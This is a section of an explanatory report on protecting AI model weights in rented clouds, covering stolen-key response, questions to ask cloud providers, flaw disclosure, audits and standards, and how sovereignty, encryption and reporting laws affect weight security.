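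The owner of a key stolen from a breached platform has to revoke it at the AI provider that issued it, because deleting it from the platform leaves the thief's copy working. Normally, staff create a new key, install it, check that the product works and then revoke the old one. If a thief may already have the key, staff should revoke it first and accept a short outage.

The outage may not be short, however. Cooper (2026) announced in *Security Disclosure* that Railway had paused all deployments while asking customers to replace every key. Customers who could change a key only by deploying a new version had to choose between leaving the stolen key active and taking their product offline. A program avoids this choice if it fetches its key at runtime from a store hosted by another company. Staff should practise replacing keys and time how long it takes.

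Temporary credentials make it less urgent to respond to a theft. If a program proves its identity to the AI provider and gets a credential that expires after an hour, a thief can still test a stolen copy within 30 minutes, but the copy will have expired by the time a reseller wants it four days later. This protection doesn't work as long as the thief can get new credentials through the platform. The AI provider and the platform must also both support temporary credentials, which a customer should check before signing a contract.

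AI providers can act faster than customers because they can see one address testing keys from several organizations. Railway asked providers to revoke its customers' keys without waiting for the owners. Some providers also log affected users out and remove their payment cards when they detect abuse, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*. Revoking keys without warning interrupts honest customers' products, so providers and customers should agree beforehand on when it is justified.

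After replacing the keys, the owner should search for anything the thief left behind. Google's researchers found hidden accounts that would have let intruders return, one of them disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The owner should also save the usage records before they expire, since it may need them to dispute the charges.

Providers differ in whether they refund customers whose keys leak. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding customers, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, and Anthropic was still discussing what to do when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, enforced its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers didn't refund, but a customer whose key leaks from its own code, or from a company with less money than Railway, may have to pay the whole bill.

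## Choosing a cloud provider and checking its claims

A developer that rents its machines depends on the provider for many of the protections described so far, and some providers do much less than their customers assume. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters (groups of connected AI machines) from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the testers could see information about other customers on several clusters. On one cluster, they took over machines belonging to a second customer account they had set up for the test. They used only published flaws and incorrect settings. Most of the detailed cases involve a single provider, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

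### Six questions for a provider

The table lists the questions in the order a developer should ask them. If the first answer is unsatisfactory, a good answer to the second question gives little assurance, because someone who controls the hardware can often get around the separation between tenants.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the hardware and the management network? | A short list of roles, a separate network with one guarded entrance, and a record of every visit | "Only authorized staff", or one key that opens every machine |
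| How do you separate tenants? | Whole machines for one customer, separate networks and storage, and a full wipe between customers | Containers alone, or a firewall on a shared network |
| Who holds the keys? | The developer, on a system the provider can't administer | The provider, which promises not to look |
| Which subcontractors run the site? | The name, task and access of each one, with notice before any change | "Trusted partners" |
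| How do you disclose flaws? | Prompt notice of any flaw that could have exposed the developer's machines, including fixed ones | Notice only when customers have to act |
| What can an outsider verify? | Audit reports for this site, permission to test, and logs the developer can copy | A certification badge on a website |

### Access to the hardware

Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart the server and change its firmware (low-level software) remotely. It works independently of the operating system, so whoever controls this small computer can take over a rented server even if the developer controls all the ordinary software on it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a new operating system and even a new disk.

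NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI clouds, calls for these controllers to be on a dedicated, restricted network that administrators can enter only through a specially protected machine. A developer can check part of this by trying to reach the management network from a rented server. The SemiAnalysis testers found some of these networks open. They also found a provider whose own key gave full access to every machine in a cluster without a password, so a thief would have needed only that key.

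How a provider secures its network cards is a separate question. Many AI servers use cards with their own processor and operating system, and providers rely on them to keep customers apart. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the administrator of the server they sit in. When a provider rents out a whole machine, that administrator is the customer, who could tamper with the card before the next customer arrives. Reinstalling the server's software wouldn't undo this. A strong answer is that the provider uses the card's stricter mode and reinstalls its software between customers. NVIDIA's requirements for wiping machines mention drives, accelerator memory and start-up settings, but not the network card by name.

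### Separation, keys and subcontractors

In the worst case that Nanos and colleagues describe, customers shared the software that controlled the cluster, although its maker advised against this in the documentation. Much of the other software was more than two years out of date. One customer sold access to open-weight models, so an attacker could have read the prompts of that company's users and possibly changed the answers. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months.

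Another provider's monitoring dashboard was supposed to show each customer only its own machines, but the key it used could read every customer's records. The customers included banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. The records covered project names, hardware use and numbers of requests. A rival could learn a good deal from them about how a developer deploys its models, though it would not get any weights.

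On several providers' machines, the testers also escaped from containers through the NVIDIA toolkit flaw that Wiz had published a year earlier. They were still inside a virtual machine, and this second barrier limited the damage, although they didn't try to break it.

Frontier developers usually avoid much of this by renting whole machines without the provider's software. They generally give the provider's staff only read access to their systems. But machines with one tenant may still share a network. The testers rented four machines from one provider and, using all four, could find 80 machines on the network.

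A developer can test a provider's claim that the developer holds the encryption keys by asking what the provider could hand over if a court demanded the stored weights. If it could hand over only encrypted files, the claim is true. The developer should ask the same question about backups and the provider's support tools.

The list of subcontractors has to cover the particular site, because a provider may own one building and rent space or whole clusters in another. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that the lowest-rated providers in SemiAnalysis's first ranking lacked basic security certifications, and that some offered machines from other suppliers that also lacked them. A developer should therefore ask who repairs the servers and who can enter the building, and get the right to object when the provider brings in a new subcontractor.

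### Flaws that providers fix themselves

When a provider finds a flaw in its own service, it can usually fix it for every customer at once. For years, providers published such flaws only when customers had to do something. Under a 2019 rule, companies could assign a CVE (a public identifier) to a flaw in a cloud service if customers or other companies had to act.

Microsoft promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to take any action. Google made the same promise that year (SecurityWeek, *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*). Under the CVE program's newer rules, companies "should" publish flaws that could cause significant harm, so they can still choose not to.

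Both companies have since disclosed flaws of this kind. In May 2026, Microsoft issued eight critical advisories in one day, five of them with the maximum severity score of 10, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* (2026). One of the affected services was Entra ID, which manages identities and logins. Google Cloud's bulletins for 2026 include a critical flaw that could have let one customer take over another's code repositories.

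Providers differ in how they disclose flaws rated below critical. Google Cloud gave a 2026 CVE to a flaw it rated "high" and had fixed in December 2025, but its September 2025 bulletin on high-severity flaws in Looker Studio, a reporting tool, listed no CVE. Amazon says in AWS's *Vulnerability management* that it discloses flaws with "actual or potential customer impact". That sounds broader than Microsoft's and Google's promises, but Amazon decides what counts as impact.

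The Atlantic Council brief points out that rating a flaw's severity takes judgement. A provider that rates flaws itself and publishes only the critical ones therefore controls which flaws the public learns about.

Some providers also pay outside researchers to report flaws. These programs are voluntary, and providers choose which services to cover and don't have to publish the reports they receive. Google's cloud program had paid out about $3.6 million in the year before the brief appeared in March 2026. Among the AI-focused providers, Nanos and colleagues know of only one with a paid program, Together. The others offer at best a contact address, which gives researchers less reason to look for flaws.

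Wiz supports a public database of known cloud flaws, but the database's maintainers can't make providers contribute. Nobody systematically checks for the same flaw across providers. When one provider publishes a flaw, a developer with weights in several clouds can do a small part of this checking by asking the other providers in writing whether they have looked for it.

### Should providers publish every flaw?

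Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains why the company then reserved CVEs mostly for flaws that required customers to act. A cloud fix protects everyone immediately, and Microsoft preferred to notify affected customers directly. It also wanted to control sensitive details until those customers had time to act. Publishing everything could make it harder for security teams to find the few notices that matter to them among hundreds of others.

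Publication also helps attackers. Nanos and colleagues note that attackers read a notice on the same day as defenders, and that current AI models make it easier to turn a description into a working attack. Another provider may still have the flaw after the one that published it has fixed it. This is a serious objection to publication as long as nobody checks across providers.

A fix doesn't tell customers whether someone exploited the flaw before it was fixed. A developer that knows when its machines were exposed can search its own logs and replace keys. It can also compare providers' records, although a provider that publishes more flaws may just be more honest. Microsoft changed its position in 2024, arguing that openness helps it and its partners learn. It added a filter for customers who only want notices that require action, which largely answers the complaint about the number of notices.

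The filter doesn't deal with the risk from attackers, but delaying publication could. The provider would tell affected customers and other providers first. How long the delay should last is less clear. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, argues that flaws found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", because other people can find them with the same models. If he is right, a long delay protects customers less than it used to.

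A developer's contract can require the provider to report any flaw that could have exposed the developer's machines, when the exposure began and ended, and whether there is evidence in the logs that anyone used the flaw. The logs must be kept long enough to check this. NVIDIA requires at least 30 days, but the intruders in Microsoft's 2023 email breach had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

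### What auditors and standards can confirm

Providers often offer a SOC 2 report as evidence, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. NVIDIA accepts type 1, but a developer with valuable weights should ask for type 2 and check which sites and services it covers. Guo and Tomlinson add that snapshot audits suit AI data centers poorly because models and storage change constantly. They want automated records that operators can check continuously.

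Even a good audit may test the wrong things. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, against the simple case of a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. The standards weren't designed for such a site and don't sufficiently cover checkpoints. They also rely on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most training traffic moves between accelerators, possibly too fast to inspect. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely call for enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

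The Foundation for American Innovation says developers should keep using these standards. It recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems, writing down where they don't fit, and treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the site.

NIST's draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, is a step towards a better standard. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need protection from hostile code that customers might run. The draft recommends continuous checks on every user and device, hardware protection for data in use, and human approval for critical actions.

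These recommendations are general, however, and cover only the computing systems, not the site or its staff. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026 and took comments until September 25. A developer learns little from a provider's claim to "comply" with the draft, because the draft has few requirements specific enough for an auditor to check. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the guidance is voluntary but could enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. The firm also finds that the draft emphasizes operators' duties more than those of tenants and model owners.

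NIST is developing more specific controls in a separate project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, renamed in October 2026. It plans a set for AI developers, but the project's own documents so far are a concept paper and an outline about predictive AI. Until NIST publishes that set, a developer can attach the relevant parts of RAND's 262 controls for SL3, published six months after the foundation's analysis, to its contract.

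### Owned sites, hyperscalers and AI-focused providers

A developer with its own data center has no other tenants or cloud company administrators to guard against. It can also design the building and network for SL4 or SL5 from the start. But it has to hire people to guard the site, check the firmware and watch the management network, and it still depends on chip makers and building contractors. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that AI data centers use some components made in China, which could give attackers a way in regardless of who owns the site. The Institute for Progress' *Special compute zones* argues that neither developers nor data center operators are equipped to keep out sophisticated attackers. That paper is making a case for government help, but the SL5 Task Force has reached a similar view. For a developer with a small security team, an owned site could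 easily be less safe than a rented one.

Hyperscalers have large security teams and publish more about their flaws, and Amazon has designed its own system to keep its operators out of customers' data. But because hyperscalers are so large, one failure can affect many customers, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key did. They also make ordinary mistakes. In the SemiAnalysis tests, Microsoft's Azure passed several checks for outdated software but ran an NVIDIA driver older than the recommended minimum in both environments tested.

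Security varies so much among AI-focused providers that the category is a poor guide. Brackett warns that these newer companies may lack mature security operations. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful had an automated way to follow security notices, and that most of the others patched monthly or less often. CoreWeave, by contrast, says in *Building for What's Next* that it checks firmware when machines start, isolates its management networks and meets SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are CoreWeave's own claims, but they are specific enough for a customer to test.

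Independent ratings help only a little. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025) rates 84 providers on ten criteria and draws on interviews with more than 140 users. The ratings also reflect performance and reliability, so they don't rank providers by security. In the first edition, Google Cloud ranked below several much younger companies.

### Does scarcity make buyers careless?

Some evidence supports Brackett's concern that buyers short of AI chips will put speed before security, though most of it is about providers. One provider told the SemiAnalysis testers that it had left out a network security key in its rush to give them the machines. In a discussion summarized in theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos says that fast delivery is non-negotiable for the providers' economics and that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic contributes to the shortage. RAND also doubts that voluntary commitments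 are enough, partly because of competitive pressure on AI developers.

Some evidence about buyers points the other way. According to Nanos and colleagues, the security chiefs of newer AI labs now take part in negotiations with providers, and frontier developers insist on renting whole machines and on strict access rules. According to the firm's 2025 ranking, large businesses mainly rented from hyperscalers and CoreWeave and rarely from newer providers, though they may have cared more about reliability than security. Chips aren't always scarce either. Patel, Chen and Nishball described the rental market as a buyers' market in March 2025.

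Haste also doesn't explain all the faults, since a provider running software more than two years old has had plenty of time to update it. The evidence supports the claim that rushed providers make mistakes, but it doesn't show that any frontier developer knowingly accepted weak security to get chips sooner. Smaller customers are probably at greater risk because they have less power to refuse a provider's standard terms.

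### Two bids for the same work

Suppose a developer needs 8,000 accelerators for a year to train an unreleased model and wants to meet SL3. Two AI-focused providers each offer to supply whole machines.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per accelerator-hour | $2.20 | $2.80 |
| Start | In 6 weeks | In 16 weeks |
| Management network | "Fully isolated", with no test results | Recent outside test; the developer may repeat it |
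| Wiping between tenants | Disks only | Disks, memory, firmware and network cards |
| Keys | In the provider's key service | In the developer's own service |
| Subcontractors | Names the building's owner but not the repair company | Names everyone with access |
| Fixed flaws | Notice only if the customer must act | Notice within 72 hours |
| Audit | SOC 2 type 1 for the company | SOC 2 type 2 for this site |

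Bid B costs $0.60 more per hour, or about $42 million over the year. If the developer estimates that each week of delay costs it $4 million, the ten extra weeks add $40 million, bringing the difference to $82 million. If a theft of the model would cost the developer $1 billion, Bid B is worth the extra money only if it reduces the chance of theft during the year by at least 8.2 percentage points. Nobody can reliably estimate that reduction from two sets of documents, and the calculation leaves out harm to the public.

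The developer could better use the $82 million figure to see how much it could spend on improving Bid A. It could ask the provider to name the repair company, reinstall all the firmware and let an outside team test the management network and tenant separation. It could also run its own key service. If this takes four weeks and costs another $5 million, the total is $21 million, and Bid A is still $61 million cheaper.

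The developer should make these changes a condition of the contract and keep the weights and new training code off the machines until the provider passes the test. During those four weeks, the developer could use some of the machines for experiments with published models and methods. If the provider refuses the test or won't name the repair company, the developer should choose Bid B, because it couldn't judge the risk of Bid A.

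If Bid A passes the test, its contract still needs two terms that Bid B offered: notice of fixed flaws within 72 hours and the right to repeat the test. A repeat may be needed because the provider could replace a contractor or change a network setting the week after the first test. The contract should also state how long the provider keeps its logs.

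## Judging whether a policy strengthens or weakens cloud security

A contract can specify who may enter a data center and how soon a provider must report a flaw, but it can't override the law of the country where the servers are. Governments increasingly decide where cloud customers may keep their data, who may own or staff a provider, and what the provider must hand over on demand. Few of these rules mention AI models, but they affect how many copies of the weights exist and who can access them.

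### Four questions to ask about a rule

| Question | The rule helps if it | The rule harms if it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights or keys? | Takes people, companies or governments off the list | Gives new ones access |
| How many sites and companies must the developer trust? | Lets the developer use a few well-guarded ones | Forces it to add copies or intermediaries |
| How fast can defenders fix flaws and warn each other? | Protects those who share warnings | Delays patches or keeps out foreign specialists |
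| What evidence can outsiders check? | Produces test results, logs or audits | Relies on a label or a nationality, or forbids disclosure |

The answers don't add up to a score, because a rule that gives another government access to the decryption keys can do more harm than a good audit requirement can offset. A rule may also be worth some extra risk to the weights if it serves another purpose, such as preventing anyone abroad from switching off a hospital's computers.

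Suppose a country requires its residents' conversations with chatbots to stay within its borders. Although the law doesn't cover model weights, a developer that wants to sell its best model there has to send a complete copy of the weights, because the model can answer prompts only on machines that have them in memory. The developer could avoid sending its best weights by offering a smaller model or staying out of the market.

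### Europe's rules on location and ownership

France's SecNumCloud, a certification scheme for cloud providers, requires data to stay in the country and limits foreign ownership. It applies to government agencies and "operators of national importance", according to Brackett. American companies responded by partnering with French firms, which manage a local version of the American cloud. Google works with Thales, and Microsoft with Orange and Capgemini.

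When a model is served through such a partnership, the French operator's staff may run the service instead of the American company's. The developer still depends on the American company's software, so it now has to trust both companies.

By December 2025, attempts to put similar requirements into an EU-wide certificate for cloud services had failed because eight countries, including Ireland, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands, opposed them. The European Commission took up the issue again in June 2026 with a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the proposal addresses the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers.

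The proposal defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. A German article, *Cloud*, lists the share of government data that the Commission expects at each level. The table's last column applies the first two questions above to a model served at each level.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data | Effect on a model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centers | 70 percent | Needs a copy in the EU; a foreign provider may still control it |
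| 2 | No state outside the EU can shut the service down remotely | 20 percent | Keeps the service running, but does little for secrecy |
| 3 | Headquarters and control in the EU, staff with European nationality | 9 percent | Fewer foreign governments can give the provider orders, but the developer has fewer providers to choose from |
| 4 | Stricter still, with requirements for hardware | The remaining 1 percent or so | Hard to meet for a large model, since advanced AI chips come from outside the EU |

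According to Mondaq's *EU:s initiativ för digital suveränitet*, level 1 would normally be the minimum for public contracts, and only levels 2 to 4 require an independent outside audit. If the Commission's expectations are right, about 70 percent of government data would sit at level 1, where no outside audit is required.

The proposal is not yet law. The two members leading the European Parliament's work on the act presented a draft report on November 11, 2026. They warned of "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", and asked for common standards and accredited auditors so that a certificate means the same in every country (Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026)). Their draft is not the final position of the Parliament, which still has to negotiate with the member states.

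### The case against judging a cloud by its location

Brackett argues that location is at best a proxy for security. Container escapes and attacks through badly configured storage accounts work the same way in Paris as in Virginia. National versions of a cloud usually run the same software as the original, so they have the same flaws. They also give the provider more separate systems to patch and monitor.

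Location rules can also make it harder to detect and respond to intrusions. If a provider can't send security records across a border, its analysts may not notice that the same intruder is active in two countries. A rule that discourages companies from hiring foreign incident response firms makes it harder for them to get some of the best help. Brackett describes a case in which Portugal's data protection authority fined the national statistics institute €4.3 million for using Cloudflare, an American network security company, in its census.

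Keeping everything in one country is also risky in an emergency. Before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine suspended its localization rules and moved essential government data to clouds abroad, so that an attack on its data centers wouldn't destroy the only copies.

Brackett's evidence on cost is weaker because it includes filings by industry groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members would have to pay for the extra sites and staff. A newer think tank study has the same problem, since a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for it. The study put the cost of the EU proposal at €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion (ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*). Up to €80 billion of the study's total is the cost to private companies, which depends on the EU extending the rules beyond public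 contracts. Without that €80 billion, the study's estimate is still about twice the Commission's.

The argument is strongest for ordinary break-ins over the internet, which make up most publicly recorded cases. It is weaker for attackers with physical access to the hardware, because the country where a machine is located determines which police can enter the building and which courts can give orders to its staff. A developer that expects a hostile state to want its model has good reason to rule out hosting it in some countries.

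Location is therefore more useful for ruling out sites than for approving them. If governments must restrict location, Brackett advises them to list the excluded countries, announce changes well ahead, and save sudden bans for emergencies, observed compromises and well-documented offenders. For everything else, Brackett prefers technical evidence that customers can check continuously, including confidential computing once it is widely available.

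### What sovereignty rules can protect

Besides hacking, supporters of sovereignty rules worry that a foreign government could legally demand the data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require a provider to produce data it controls, wherever the provider stores it. Brackett stresses that the act didn't change the warrant requirements for reading people's communications. A University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concludes that providers' duty to disclose data also covers data in European data centers. Both can be right, because a warrant requirement limits when authorities may demand data but doesn't exclude data stored abroad.

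If so, level 1 of the EU proposal doesn't address this concern, because an American company could run the European data center. Level 3 does, because it requires European control. Customers who hold their own encryption keys get similar protection, but only for stored data.

Dependence on foreign providers is a separate problem that encryption doesn't solve. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the EU cloud market, while European providers' share has fallen to 13 percent. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members leading the Parliament's work, warns that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off". This risk is probably the best argument for building European capacity. As Ukraine's experience shows, it is a stronger reason to have a second provider ready than to keep all data at home.

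Supporters also want providers to answer to local courts. A regulator can more easily fine a company or demand its records if the company has staff and property in the country. That can help after a breach, when customers need logs that only the provider has. But a repressive government can also threaten the local staff. Russia and Vietnam require technology companies to have local offices, and critics describe those rules as tools of coercion.

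Some people who want less dependence also criticize the proposal. Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They object that it presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but handles it with the tools of information security. This distinction is useful for judging the act, because a rule meant to keep services running may succeed without making the weights any safer.

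### Limits on support staff

Rules about who may maintain a system address access more directly, but they can fail if they set the wrong requirements. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. According to ProPublica reporting cited by Brackett, Microsoft met the requirement with "digital escorts", who had security clearances but lacked technical expertise. They supervised engineers elsewhere, including some in China, who worked on systems used for national security.

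An escort with a security clearance was always formally in charge, but one who couldn't understand a command couldn't tell a repair from an attack. The restriction therefore left foreign engineers with influence over the systems and added a person whom an attacker could deceive. Microsoft has reportedly stopped using the arrangement for the department.

A better rule would test the supervisor's technical ability as well as checking their clearance. It could require a qualified engineer to review each command before it runs, a time limit on outside access, and a log that the customer can read. An inspector could check compliance by asking a supervisor to explain a few commands from the log. Engineers with both the skill and the clearance are scarce, and a provider that needs them day and night in every country will either pay a lot or respond slowly when something breaks. A system that gives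 its operators no way to read customer data needs fewer of these checks.

### Who stores the keys

Some governments require encryption keys to stay in their country. Apple keeps keys for Chinese users' accounts in China, and Google offers a service designed to meet a similar requirement in Saudi Arabia. Such rules can strengthen or weaken security, depending on who holds the keys and what data they decrypt.

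A rule that makes customers leave their encryption keys with a state-approved local company, instead of holding the keys themselves, gives one more company a way to read the data. Attackers know how valuable these intermediaries are. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, has been attacked repeatedly, including through its customer support portal.

AI services use at least two kinds of encryption key, including those for users' records and those for the model's weights. A government may want the key to its own citizens' records stored locally, which needn't affect the weights. But if the rule also covers the developer's key to the weights, a court order or a break-in at the local company holding it could expose the whole model. A developer should therefore ask for the rule to name the data it covers, and keep the weight key outside the country.

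South Korea requires government clouds to use its national encryption algorithms. Few companies elsewhere use them, so a provider has to maintain special software for one market.

### Demands for access to encrypted data

When a government wants a company to keep the ability to read its customers' data, those customers can lose a security feature. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' own devices, so Apple can't read that data even if a court orders it to. After receiving a secret order called a technical capability notice, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way around it.

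The first version of the order could reportedly have covered users outside Britain, and the government withdrew it after objections from Washington. A revised version reportedly covers only British users, and Apple complained about it to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in July 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*).

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It rejected the argument that confirming this would damage national security, but it hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin reports that the tribunal has scheduled a full hearing for the first half of 2027, while TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* says only that a final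 hearing is expected that year. Until then, the notice remains in force and British users can't turn the feature on.

The government compares its powers to a judge's authority to order a search of a home or a parcel. It says that strict safeguards apply and that it never gets direct access to a company's systems. These safeguards limit only what officials may do. Even if the government never misuses the notice, more people could reach the data, because the company now has to hold the keys and a thief could break in and use them.

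The known notice concerns iCloud accounts, not model weights, but it could still affect training methods. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple holds the keys to British users' device backups, notes and photos. If a researcher in London photographs a whiteboard and the picture is stored in iCloud, Apple could be made to hand it over. A developer can deal with this by keeping research off personal devices.

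The secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies that receive such notices are generally not allowed to say so. A customer that asks its cloud provider whether a government can access its keys may therefore get an incomplete answer, which the provider may be legally unable to correct. Publicly confirming that a notice exists, while withholding the details, would give customers some evidence without exposing an investigation.

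### Exporting the American AI stack

In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of the American "AI stack", meaning packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Exporting chips doesn't move any model weights, but exporting a closed model to run in a foreign data center puts a copy of its weights in a building that another government can enter.

The number of sites matters less than how secure each one is. Suppose a developer keeps weights at three sites, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 3 percent. Adding ten more such sites would raise it to about 12 percent. Adding one poor site instead, with a 10 percent chance of theft, would raise it to almost 13 percent.

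Exports can also improve security. An American company can make its own security standards a condition of the deal, and a buyer without an American offer may choose a provider that protects the buyer's data less well. But a host government is much harder to defend against than a government operating from abroad, because it can send inspectors, pressure local staff and spend a long time working on the hardware.

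A developer can often serve foreign customers from existing sites, with slightly slower responses. If local law or the customer requires a local copy, the developer can send a less capable model, keep the key service outside the host country, and agree in advance on what happens to the copy if relations with that country deteriorate. Brackett observes that US policy, from the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule to Trump's action plan, has focused more on chips than on the cloud. An export licence that covers the number of chips but not which models will run on them doesn't address the risk of placing model copies abroad.

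### Reporting duties for compute providers

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI could get information from the companies that rent out AI chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers keep records of large AI workloads, help verify what customers do, and enforce rules when necessary. They argue that providers can largely estimate a workload's type and how much computing it uses from information they already have, without reading the customer's code or data.

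Even a simple record, such as one showing that a customer is using 8,000 chips for 90 days, is enough to estimate the size of a training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator can tell from this that someone is training a large model. An intelligence service that stole the record would learn which provider holds the model and roughly when a valuable checkpoint will be ready.

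The provider already has most of this information for billing. The new risk comes mainly from copying many customers' records into one government database, so the reporting duty should cover as little information as possible. A report that a run has passed 10²⁵ operations may be enough for the regulator, which can ask for the exact size and location if it has reason to. The regulator should delete old reports and keep customers' names separate from the technical details.

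The effect of a reporting rule on security also depends on what companies must report. China requires technology companies to tell the government when they discover vulnerabilities, which worries American officials because the companies cooperate closely with Chinese intelligence. A state that learns of a flaw before there is a patch can exploit it. Reports of how much computing a customer used don't create that risk, though they can help a thief choose a target.

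### Weakened institutions in the United States

Companies are more willing to warn each other about attacks if they can't be sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them privacy and liability protections when they share data about threats with the government and each other.

The cyber information-sharing law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it to December 11, 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

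The House of Representatives included an extension of the cyber sharing law through 2035 in its annual defense bill. The bill would also require the government to stay able to share threat data in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep the extension in the final bill. The Senate had not started debating its own version by then. A vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 in July for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

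During a lapse, companies can still share warnings, but their lawyers have more reason to delay or refuse. A delay of hours could matter to AI developers, as in the key thefts of autumn 2026. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws, depends on the law's protections. Their claim is plausible because such a clearinghouse needs companies to volunteer information, though these groups also want the law renewed.

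The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the 2023 Microsoft intrusion and published an account of what the company had got wrong. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies. The board was only a partial solution because it couldn't compel anyone to testify. Without it, customers have to rely more on what a provider chooses to publish about its own failures.

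According to press reports in 2025, CISA had also lost about a thousand employees, nearly a third of its staff. The agency keeps its catalogue of exploited flaws and warns organizations that don't yet know they are targets. The cuts make it harder to give the agency new duties for AI, though they don't by themselves prove that its warnings have become slower or worse.

### Which improvements experts would put first

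Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Fourteen of them refined and scored the proposals at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be to carry out. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second.

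The order changes when the ranking also considers how much money and organizing each option would take and how much effort already goes into it. A public collection of trusted security tools and guidance comes first, followed by specifications for high-quality attack tests. Information sharing comes sixth, and deterrence drops out of the top ten.

Some of the people behind the ranking could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and two of them hold shares in it as founders. Another co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. They declared these interests, and RAND's independent reviewers took them into account when checking the work. The conflict matters most for the proposals on attack testing and auditing, which Irregular could sell, and less for deterrence and information sharing, which the disclosure doesn't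 link to its business. Small differences in rank also mean little because there were so few experts.

Deterrence works only if the thief expects to be caught and punished, which is hard to achieve for weights because a theft may go unnoticed. It therefore depends partly on detecting and sharing evidence, which the experts ranked lower. Deterrence also would not change who can reach the weights or how fast anyone repairs a flaw. Sharing has a more direct effect because a warning from one victim can protect the next, whoever the attacker is.

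### How to enforce security standards

Laws could also require developers to meet a security standard. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how American industries such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards enforce their security rules, then compared four approaches for AI developers. The ratings below are their judgements, not measurements.

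| Approach | Expected security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards for high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

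Existing programmes show that a strict rule can fail if nobody has the means to enforce it. The number of investigators enforcing health data rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. The federal approval scheme for cloud services became so slow that some agencies used unapproved services. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates. Officials went more than a decade without updating their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.

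Voluntary rules can also fall short because companies may not follow them fully. The North American electricity industry ran a voluntary programme for years, but some companies didn't fully comply, and the industry group itself asked Congress for the power to penalize them. Congress granted that power in 2005.

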